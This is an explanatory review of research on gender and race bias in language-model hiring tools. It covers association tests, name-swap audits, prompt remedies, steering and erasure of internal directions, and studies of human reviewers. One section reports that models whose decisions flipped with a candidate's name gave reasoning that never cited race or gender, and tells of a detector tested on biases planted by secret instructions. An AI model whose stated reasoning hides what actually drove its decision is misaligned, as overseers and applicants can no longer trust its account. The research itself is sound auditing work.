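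The study measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared in three versions, with an elite surname, a common surname or no surname. For five models, the study could rule out a difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations between the scores for elite and common surnames. One of the five, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had the strongest association of all the models. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite surnames the largest advantage, 0.095 standard deviations, although it had one of the weakest associations.

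Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. We can conclude little from either figure, because nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, which left little variation for an association score to predict. The near-zero effects are more useful, since they show that a model can strongly link a name to high status and still score a person with that name about the same as anyone else when it has relevant evidence about them.

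When these models could answer that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight did so every time, including GPT-5.4 Mini. In an earlier exploratory round that forced an answer, GPT-5.4 Mini had given elite surnames about 73 high-prestige points and common surnames 56. Forcing an answer can therefore reveal an association that does not appear when the model can decline.

Groups with similar average scores can still be shortlisted at different rates. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found that common bias measures based on average gaps, or on the distance between two groups' scores, do not reliably show who gets a limited resource.

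### A study in which associations did predict decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about association tests in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (PNAS, 2025). The 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, describes the experiments in detail.

The association task imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which people quickly sort words into categories. The model receives a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female, plus the share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male, minus 1. A score of 0 means no stereotype. If Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If 3 of Julia's 7 words and 6 of Ben's 7 fit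 the stereotype, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

In the matching decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple who will run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then suggests who should lead each workshop. The researchers built similar pairs of tasks for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On average, the models showed bias in both kinds of task, but less in the decision tasks.

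Bai and colleagues measured the relationship between the two tasks only in GPT-4. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 73 percent at a score of 1. The relationship was statistically significant, but its strength varied across race, gender, religion and health. The word-sorting score predicted decisions better than a score based on embeddings.

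### Why the pairing of tasks may explain the disagreement

The workshop decision is nearly the same question as the word-sorting task. A model that has paired "wedding" with Julia and "office" with Ben can give Julia the wedding workshop by repeating that pairing. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that they tailored the decisions to the associations. This fits the earlier experiments, in which correlations appeared only when the association test and the task shared words or a dataset.

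GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so that the researchers could pair each association score with one decision. But a language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including its own earlier output. A stereotyped list of words could therefore make a stereotyped decision more likely, and the correlation would then partly measure the model's consistency within one conversation. An employer who runs a probe and screens applicants in separate conversations would not get this effect. Researchers could remove it by running the two tasks that way too and comparing the results stereotype by stereotype.

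The forced choice between Julia and Ben may have strengthened the relationship too, since GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person at a time. It then approved of female students studying science 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent, so the stereotype was still present but changed few answers. Most screening software works more like this one-person format, and it uses real résumés.

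Finally, the studies correlated different things. Bai and colleagues compared prompts within GPT-4, while Lum and colleagues mostly compared models. Both could be right, because GPT-4 might make its most biased decisions where its associations are strongest, while its average association score might still be useless for comparing it with Claude. In the preprint, larger models had stronger associations but did not make more biased decisions, which gives some reason to expect this.

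Together, the results suggest that a probe is informative about a decision that closely resembles it. Asking whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" suits a job, with no résumés, is fairly similar to a sentence probe, while scoring a detailed application is very different.

### The same model on callbacks and pay

Even between two employment decisions, the same model can favor women in one and men in the other. The table compares Gao and colleagues' callback results for two models with Born and colleagues' salary results.

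| | Gao and colleagues | Born and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's role | Hiring manager | Adviser to the candidate |
| Jobs | Entry-level | Professional |
| Required answer | "Yes" or "no" to a phone screen | Target salary and range, then a ranking of terms |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No reliable gap (+0.11 points) | Higher salaries for men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favoured women (−0.53 points) | $1,594 more for men |

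Random error is unlikely to explain these results. With 48,048 pairs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4-mini's callback gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the salary gaps were significant in every model. A slight lean can change a dollar figure without changing a yes-or-no answer. That might explain GPT-5.4-mini's results, but it can't explain Llama's, because the gap changed direction.

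The different jobs and prompts could have caused the contrast, but Gerszberg and colleagues found the same contrast in most of the older models they tested, even when the résumés were identical. So changing only the question can change which gender a model favors.

Closely related questions can also produce different results. Gerszberg and colleagues included non-binary candidates, identified by "(they/them)" after a gender-neutral name. The models generally rated these candidates as the most qualified but showed no consistent preference for hiring them over men. Llama 2 7B and Mistral offered them lower salaries than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them higher ones.

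This is a problem for any single bias score, however carefully researchers measure it. If a probe rated Llama 3.3 70B as biased against women, the rating would match the model's salary advice but not its callback decisions. An employer who plans to use a model for both tasks needs an audit of each.

### Stereotypes that models form from feedback

A model can also make unequal decisions about groups it initially had no associations with. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that psychologists had earlier given to people. The groups were invented ethnicities, not genders. Yildirim (2026) gives their names as Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

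In each round, the player assigns candidates from several groups to jobs and then learns whether the hire succeeded. All the groups are equally good at every job, but the player doesn't know that. If a Tufa doctor does badly, the player may never hire another Tufa as a doctor, and so never finds out that the failure was bad luck. The player may also keep hiring Reku doctors after one does well, and learn nothing about the other groups.

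Suppose every candidate has a 90 percent chance of success, and a player keeps hiring from the first group to succeed in each job. After 40 hires, one group might hold nearly every doctor's post, with about 36 successes. The player's success rate would be no lower than if it had hired equally from all four groups, so an employer who checked only whether the new staff performed well would see nothing wrong.

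People playing the game developed stereotypes in this way, and the models divided the groups between jobs even more sharply. Yildirim reports that of the 15 models the researchers tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 separated the groups the most. Within a model family, newer and larger models tended to separate them more. The researchers attribute this to better models drawing more precise conclusions from past results, which leads them to repeat what worked and explore less. Their experiments support this, since the separation reliably fell when they explicitly rewarded the models for exploring, while most other changes had little effect.

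A probe set could not have predicted these decisions, because the models had no associations with the group names before the game. It is unknown whether the same happens with gender. Models already associate men and women with particular jobs, so they might start with those assignments, and successful hires could then reinforce them. But training against gender bias might make them more careful than they were with the Tufa. The risk also depends on how an employer sets up the software. A tool that reads each application in a new conversation gets no feedback, whereas a hiring agent that keeps a record of past hires and their performance gets feedback much as the models did in the game.

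## Experiments that alter the résumé, the prompt or the model's internals

A correlation between a model's associations and its decisions doesn't show that one causes the other. Larger models, for example, might have stronger stereotypes and also be stricter screeners, so the two would rise together even if stereotypes never affected a decision. An experiment can test for causation by changing one suspected cause and holding everything else constant. For instance, if deleting applicants' names from their résumés closes a gap between men and women, the names were producing that gap.

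The same experiments also test remedies. An employer can edit the résumé, add an instruction to the prompt or, with an open model, change its internal computations. A useful remedy must remove the gender gap without reversing it, preserve the model's ability to judge applicants, and still work when the job or company changes.

### Deleting the name

The Japanese audit, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two remedies for the preference for women that it found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare in the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10, with each résumé submitted under 12 male and 12 female first names and the surname Sato. For the first remedy, OpenAI's Privacy Filter program successfully replaced every name with a placeholder.

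With names visible, women scored 0.139 points higher than men. Removing the names reduced that advantage by 0.135 points and otherwise hardly changed the scores.

This result was almost certain because the applications in each pair differed only in the name. Once the filter removed the names, the applications were identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. The result confirms that the name was the gender cue, but it can't show whether deleting names would hide the gender of real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways.

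GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the estimates above cover only the other four models. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict with GPT-4o's safety filter. They did not test a more ordinary label, such as the "Candidate A" that Rozado used, which might avoid the refusals.

### What a nameless résumé still reveals

*Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how much gender information remains in a résumé without a name. The researchers wrote 100 such résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with men or women from four ethnic groups. The hobbies included building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified the applicant's gender as the résumé gained more details. The F1 score measures accuracy, with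 1 for perfect answers and about 0.5 for guessing between two equally common groups.

| Personal details on the résumé | F1 score for gender |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.98 |

People who saw all the details did about as well, with a score of 0.96.

When 18 models scored the résumés, those with men's details ranked higher than those with women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place in a ranking of eight groups. Most name-swap audits of recent models have found the opposite. An employer who deletes names but leaves hobbies could therefore replace a small advantage for women with a small advantage for men.

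One possible reason is that some of the details look relevant to the job. A robotics club, unlike baking, suggests technical interest. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the eight groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. But ethnicity largely determined that ranking, so its stability is weak evidence about gender. The researchers also chose stereotypical details on purpose, and most real résumés probably reveal less.

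Wording can also reveal gender, as the Bocconi team's classifier showed with model-written résumés. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) found a weaker effect in letters for a medical residency programme. Models still identified the applicant's gender 63 percent of the time after the researchers replaced all names and pronouns with female ones. Masking the most revealing words lowered this only to 60 percent.

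Some languages add gender cues that a tool built for English would miss. German job titles often have a male and a female form, such as "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" for someone who works in business. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) neutralised these titles so that it could test what else in a résumé reveals gender.

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes a process that removes names from résumés first, then words such as "waitress", then hobbies, and finally whichever remaining words best predict gender. The researchers point out that cutting a résumé down to a handful of skills would hide gender well but also lose useful information about the applicant's work.

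Career gaps are especially difficult to handle because they are part of a person's work history but may also suggest that a woman has had children. *BiasLab* cites research linking interrupted careers to wage penalties of up to 31 percent for returning mothers. It asked ten models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one. All ten leaned towards yes, but their answers don't show how they would judge actual résumés. A better test would add the same two-year gap to a man's and a woman's otherwise identical résumés and check whether it hurts the woman's chances more.

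### Telling the model to ignore gender

The second remedy in the Japanese audit was an instruction telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Women's average advantage fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change small enough to be chance. The confidence interval suggests that the instruction removed at most about two fifths of the gap. All five models still favoured women, so the instruction did not overcorrect. The researchers tested only one wording, and a different one might work better.

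Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning about legal consequences, which also ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups
- advice to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on fairness, which warned that a model might favour one group even with good intentions

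Seven models screened real résumés for IT jobs and output yes or no for an interview. The simple prompt gave little information about the employer. The realistic prompt named Meta as the employer and included job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Every prompt included one of the four fairness instructions, and the table shows the callback gap averaged over them (negative values favour women).

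| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with Meta's details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −3.8 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.3 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.2 | −0.3 |

With the simple prompt, six of the seven models had gaps close to zero. Adding Meta's details widened the gap in every model, though barely in Gemma 2. Each instruction was tested on only about 220 to 240 pairs per model, so a single changed decision moves a gap by almost half a percentage point. The smallest differences in the table therefore mean little.

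Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page had caused the change, but when they deleted it, the gaps in the leading commercial models stayed about the same size. Another possible reason is that the added details made some models stricter. Mistral accepted 87 percent of applicants with the simple prompt and 40 percent with Meta's details, so more applicants were probably close to its cut-off. Strictness can't be the only factor, because Gemma 2 also became stricter and its gap hardly changed.

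The results were most unequal when the researchers also told the models to give brief reasons and accept only exceptional candidates, roughly the top 10 percent. When given the advice about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 28 of 222 applications from women and 14 of 222 from men, an impact ratio of 0.50. No instruction was reliably best. The long fairness statement produced the smallest gap for GPT-4o in this test but the largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 36 percent of men and 50 percent of women.

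Other attempts to reduce bias through the prompt have also been unreliable. The Bocconi team's neutrality instruction barely changed its results, and its instruction to favour women overcorrected. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a diversity statement nor a request for reasons consistently reduced bias, and the request for reasons made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone. In the Singapore study, asking for a short explanation reduced the differences between groups in some models and increased them in others.

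None of these experiments can show whether an instruction makes a model better or worse at choosing staff, because nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well.

### The same models before and after post-training

Many researchers suspect that post-training causes the preference for women, but their audits compared different models from different years. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, where the 29 models studied included ten raw models and their post-trained versions. They generated candidate profiles for 177 US occupations, stated each candidate's gender, and had the models make hiring decisions.

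Every post-trained model favoured women, selecting them on average 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men. In the matched pairs, post-training increased the effect of being a woman by 396 percent. On the researchers' scale, the preference for women rose from about 3 percent to about 13 percent. This comparison is the best evidence so far that post-training produces most of the preference.

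The comparison between raw and post-trained models is weaker evidence that post-training specifically teaches models to favour women. The raw models barely responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235 to 352 percent, so the weight on gender grew by only about 10 to 50 percent relative to qualifications. Much of the change may come from models learning to use the whole profile, including gender. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it can't identify which stage matters.

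The advantage for women depended on what else the profile contained. When profiles left out work experience, post-training lowered women's chances relative to men's by about 6 percent compared with complete profiles. This is a reason to be cautious about deleting large parts of a résumé to make screening fairer, although a profile with no work history is an extreme case.

### How to read and change gender inside a model

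A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called *activations*. It computes a new list at each layer, and the activations for "accountant" can differ between Maria's résumé and David's.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as gender, from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "woman" if the total is above a threshold and "man" if it is below. Researchers train it on texts about men and women and test it on new ones. If it is right much more often than chance, the activations contain information about gender that a linear classifier can extract.

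A model has to keep track of a candidate's gender to write "she" in a summary of her career, so a probe would probably detect gender even in a model that treats men and women identically. To find out whether a model uses this signal in its decisions, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the decisions change.

They usually do this by *steering*. They average the activations for texts about women, subtract the average for texts about men, and scale the difference to a length of 1. The result, v, is a direction that points from "man" towards "woman". Adding a multiple of v to the activations x pushes the model towards "woman", and subtracting it pushes the model towards "man". To remove the direction altogether, they use a projection:

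x' = x − (x·v)v

The product x·v measures how far the activations extend along v, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if x has only two numbers, with x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then x·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activations don't extend along v at all, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged.

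*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested the effect of altering a model's internals, using pictures of ambiguous gender instead of résumés. Removing a gender direction from one middle layer of the model made "female" answers rarer, and adding the direction produced them. A random change of the same size did neither. This control is important because any large enough disturbance might alter an answer.

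Steering can also change what a model writes without erasing the original information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that adding a gender direction to Llama 2 7B made it prefer words for the chosen gender 93 percent of the time. Yet newly trained probes recovered the original gender with 99 percent accuracy, up from 78 percent before steering. The paper's own method cut this to 63 percent, but probe accuracy also dropped by 6.7 points for the person's profession, which a recruiter would want the model to keep.

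### Does gender work through perceived competence?

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, investigated whether a model represents women as more or less competent than men with the same record, and whether that difference affects whom it hires. To show this, researchers would need evidence that gender changes the model's representation of competence, that this representation changes the hiring decision, and that the hiring gap shrinks when they hold the representation fixed.

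Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences in which the speaker sounds like an expert, for example by mentioning years of study, and another in which the speaker sounds like a beginner. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a competence direction. They measured how far a candidate's activations extended along this direction, then steered three open models toward and away from competence while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

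| Model | Steered towards beginner | No steering | Steered towards expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

Steering clearly changed the decisions, but this doesn't mean that the models normally use the direction to decide. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on competence than accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that this model relies more on other attributes, such as adaptability and teamwork.

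The experiment does not establish the first part of the path, from gender to competence. The detailed results show no significant difference by gender or race in either the internal signals or the hiring rates, although Fuentes and Mueller write that the signals differ between demographic groups. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, White women averaged 34.9 on the competence direction and White men 35.1. Without a hiring gap, the researchers could not test whether the competence signal contributes to one. The margins of error on the hiring rates were also as wide as 9 points, so the study could have missed gaps of the size that larger audits report.

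### Removing the gender direction from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove an existing gap. They used short invented scenarios to find gender and race directions in four open models, then edited out both directions at every layer and for every word as the models processed real résumés.

Simply removing the directions, as in the projection formula, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. A likely reason is that zero may be far from the normal range for either men or women. If men's activations average 1 along the direction and women's average 3, a value of 0 is unusual for both. Karvonen and Marks therefore moved everyone to the midpoint, which would be 2 in this example:

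x' = x − (x·v − b)v

Here b is the midpoint between the two averages. They also adjusted the direction to account for some activations varying much more than others.

The table shows the callback gap before and after the edit in two settings. Each figure is again an average over the four fairness instructions, which were in the prompt both before and after the edit. In the second setting, the employer was General Motors and the prompt told the model to be highly selective.

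| Model | Meta, before | Meta, after | General Motors, before | General Motors, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | −6.8 | −2.4 | −3.5 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.6 | −0.7 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.3 | +0.5 | −3.3 | 0.0 |

The edit reduced every sizeable gap, which is good evidence that the models had been using the information it removed. It also carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés and from one company to another, where the instructions had failed. It reduced racial gaps when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, so it works on some cues that deleting a name would miss. Karvonen and Marks did not run that test for gender.

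The edit failed under some prompts, which the averages do not show. With the advice about hidden assumptions and Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before it. With the long fairness statement, the edited model favoured men by 3.2 points. Some of this is probably noise, but an employer would use only one prompt, so it could not rely on errors cancelling out across prompts.

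The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It had a larger effect on hiring standards. Given Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B had accepted 52 percent of men and 55 percent of women, and after the edit it accepted about 67 percent of both. Mistral's overall acceptance rate fell from 40 to 33 percent. Closing the gap can't account for these changes, because the new rates lie outside the range between the old rates for men and women. An employer would have to reset the cut-off and check that the model still chose suitable people.

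Editing a model this way also requires access to its internals. An employer that uses a commercial model through an online service usually lacks that access and would have to rely on the provider to make the edits.

### Whether the model's stated reasoning mentions gender

Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the reasoning that models wrote out before answering, using models that had shown significant gaps. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no mentions. An employer who reads a model's reasoning to check for bias might therefore not find it.

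In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted women and Black candidates 10 to 11 points more often than men and White candidates. Changing the name and pronoun reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never cited race or gender for any of them. One of these résumés appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, the model noted a military background and an unpolished format. It called Williams's skills transferable and accepted her, but treated the same background as a reason to reject Baker. The two names differ in race as well as gender, so this example can't separate the two effects.

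In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One model reads a sample of applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender or formal writing. The system then creates two versions of each application that differ in that feature and checks whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain. Finally, another model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30 percent of those cases, the system reports a hidden bias.

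In applications for a software engineering job, the system found a hidden gender bias in five of seven models, all of which favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. As a check, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to be biased, and the system detected 85 percent of these planted biases. The model that read the reasoning agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it tended to report mentions that the judges did not accept, so the system is more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that doesn't exist.

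Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, citing one race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. These mentions make some influences easier to spot, but they don't make the reasoning accurate. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the system still counted this as a mention.

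Arcuschin and colleagues compared the loan decisions of QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, with those of a related model without that training, and found the same number of hidden biases in each.

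## Human reviewers, applicants and hiring systems in use

Most audits examine only the model's output, but a recruiter usually reads that output before the employer rejects anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a Resume Builder survey in which 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. A reviewer could correct a model's bias or pass it on. Some people may also not apply if they know that software will screen them.

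### What people do with a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Other people had already rated these four work histories as similarly good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose that person, since this suggested they weren't paying attention. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

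Participants made their first choice without help. In the next three rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had set in advance but presented as coming from an AI system. These were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The moderately biased ones either copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White applicants or reversed them. The table shows how often White applicants made up the majority of the choices.

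| Recommendations | White majority recommended | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour White applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour other applicants | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour other applicants | 0% | 9% | 14% |

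People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only a little. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and thinking poorly of the recommendations did not reliably stop people from following them. When the recommendations for high-status jobs always favoured non-White applicants, even participants who rated them as poor quality chose a White majority about 45 percentage points less often than participants did without recommendations.

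Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening applicants. They chose applicants who went against the stereotype up to 13 percent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for using such tests as training.

The experiment's design made the recommendations easy to follow. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so a recommendation was a convenient way to choose between them, and overruling it had no obvious benefit. The unqualified applicant was never recommended, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a model that preferred a clearly worse candidate. The participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters who would have to work with the person they chose.

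Wilson and colleagues varied only race and made every applicant a man, because their earlier work had found larger gaps by race than by gender. If reviewers followed gender-biased recommendations as closely as those in the study followed racially biased ones, human review would remove little of the bias. For example, Claude 3 Haiku had a callback gap of −5.8 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. If a reviewer followed the model for 90 percent of applicants and ignored gender when deciding on the rest, the gap would be about −5.2 points.

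### Recruiters, recommendations and gender

The closest equivalent for gender comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter first saw a list of candidates recommended by a model that processes a job posting and a CV together and estimates how well they match. The recruiter could use the list or skip it and search by hand.

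Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which qualified women and men appeared in the recommendations, and the rates at which recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted them. Recruiters working alone treated men and women more equally than the model alone did. Results were most equal when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

This is more encouraging than the American experiment, but the recruiters worked under different conditions. They could add anyone in the database and contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy, so they rarely had to choose between one man and one woman. Jobindex also hid names, photos and gender from them, so they are unlikely to have balanced their lists on purpose, although a CV can reveal gender in other ways.

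The comparison also wasn't randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed or its industry. If they skipped the recommendations more often for, say, construction jobs, the comparison would partly reflect differences between industries.

Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment in which people chose from lists that software had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists removed gender bias in some professions, but not in others where people strongly preferred one gender. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021), participants generally preferred a career recommender that used gender to a debiased version, although the debiased version predicted careers just as accurately.

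A model can also counteract a human preference. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites a study by Avery and colleagues in which human evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see names. The gap closed when the evaluators saw an AI system's score along with the names. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which screening with a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

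Whether a recommendation helps depends on how biased the reviewer would have been without it. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant racial preference without a recommendation, so a biased one could only make their choices less equal. Evaluators who rate women lower can make fairer choices when they see a score that isn't biased against women.

### Whether women and men still apply

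Irlenbusch and colleagues studied the earlier decision of whether to apply. They had 1,191 UK residents answer three written questions as if applying for a job that involved adding numbers. Each participant was in a group of four. Those who applied would receive £16 if their answers ranked first in their group and nothing otherwise, while those who did not apply would receive £4. Someone who cared only about average earnings should therefore apply if their chance of ranking first was above 25 percent.

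Participants made this choice four times, once for each way of scoring the answers. The model was GPT-4o.

| Who gives the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who has seen GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human evaluator with GPT-4o reduced applications by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 points among men. Both drops were statistically significant. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effect was stronger for women, but the 1.4-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance, since the published significance levels imply a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

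Even if the difference were real, it would hardly change the share of women among applicants. If the potential applicants were half men and half women, women would make up 50.2 percent of applicants to a human evaluator and 49.0 percent of applicants to GPT-4o. The drop in total applications is much larger, at about 12 percent.

The researchers had also measured how willing each person was to compete, by letting them choose between a fixed payment per correct sum and a larger one that only the best of four would get. About 37 percent of men and 31 percent of women chose to compete. Most of the drop in applications came from people who chose not to compete. Among them, scoring by GPT-4o reduced applications by about 4 percentage points for both women and men. Competitive men applied at nearly the same rate whoever scored them. Applications from competitive women dropped from 55 to 50 percent,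 but this difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4o gave non-competitive women the best scores of any group, yet few of them applied. Irlenbusch and colleagues write that these women applied least often, but their figures show that 19 percent of them applied when GPT-4o gave the scores, compared with 16 percent of non-competitive men. Whichever group applied least, talent was wasted, because many people with a good chance of ranking first did not apply.

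Telling participants whether the evaluator would know their gender made no significant difference. But the margins of error were about 7 points either way, so a moderate effect is possible.

Avery and colleagues found the opposite in real recruitment for technology jobs. When applicants expected AI to assess them, the share of women among the top applicants more than doubled. The women tended to believe that software would be more objective than a person. Irlenbusch and colleagues suggest that applicants might also have taken the use of AI as a sign of what the employer was like, which they could not do in an online experiment with anonymous evaluators. What applicants believe about the software probably matters more than whether it is used. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite another experiment in which knowing that an algorithm might be biased deterred qualified women from applying, and a version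 that ignored gender reversed this effect.

### What 4 million real applications show

The largest study of a hiring system in use is Bommasani and colleagues' analysis of about 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, assessed applicants with 12 or 16 short online games rather than using language models to screen résumés. The games measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other players, then recommended applicants whose play resembled the staff's.

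The study is still useful because it shows how much the method of counting matters. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, they found that the vendor's models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths guideline. They then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing hundreds of positions.

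| Group | Applicants recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 55.1% | 1.75% | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Both methods showed little adverse impact by gender. Seventeen positions had adverse impact against women and one had it against men. If women had been as successful as men in those 17 positions, about 1,200 more of their applications would have received a recommendation. These figures exclude the 52 percent of applicants who had no recorded gender.

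Black women fared worse than the separate figures for women and for Black applicants suggest. About 44 percent of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while 35 percent of Black men's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Both percentages are higher than the 26 percent for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compared each combination of race and gender with the most successful combination. This is a tougher standard because the best of many groups tends to have a higher rate than the best of a few.

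We can't infer from these results how often a language model that reads résumés causes adverse impact, because the games don't show an applicant's name or hobbies, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. It did not fully succeed for race, so other systems may also be biased even if their developers say they have tested for bias.

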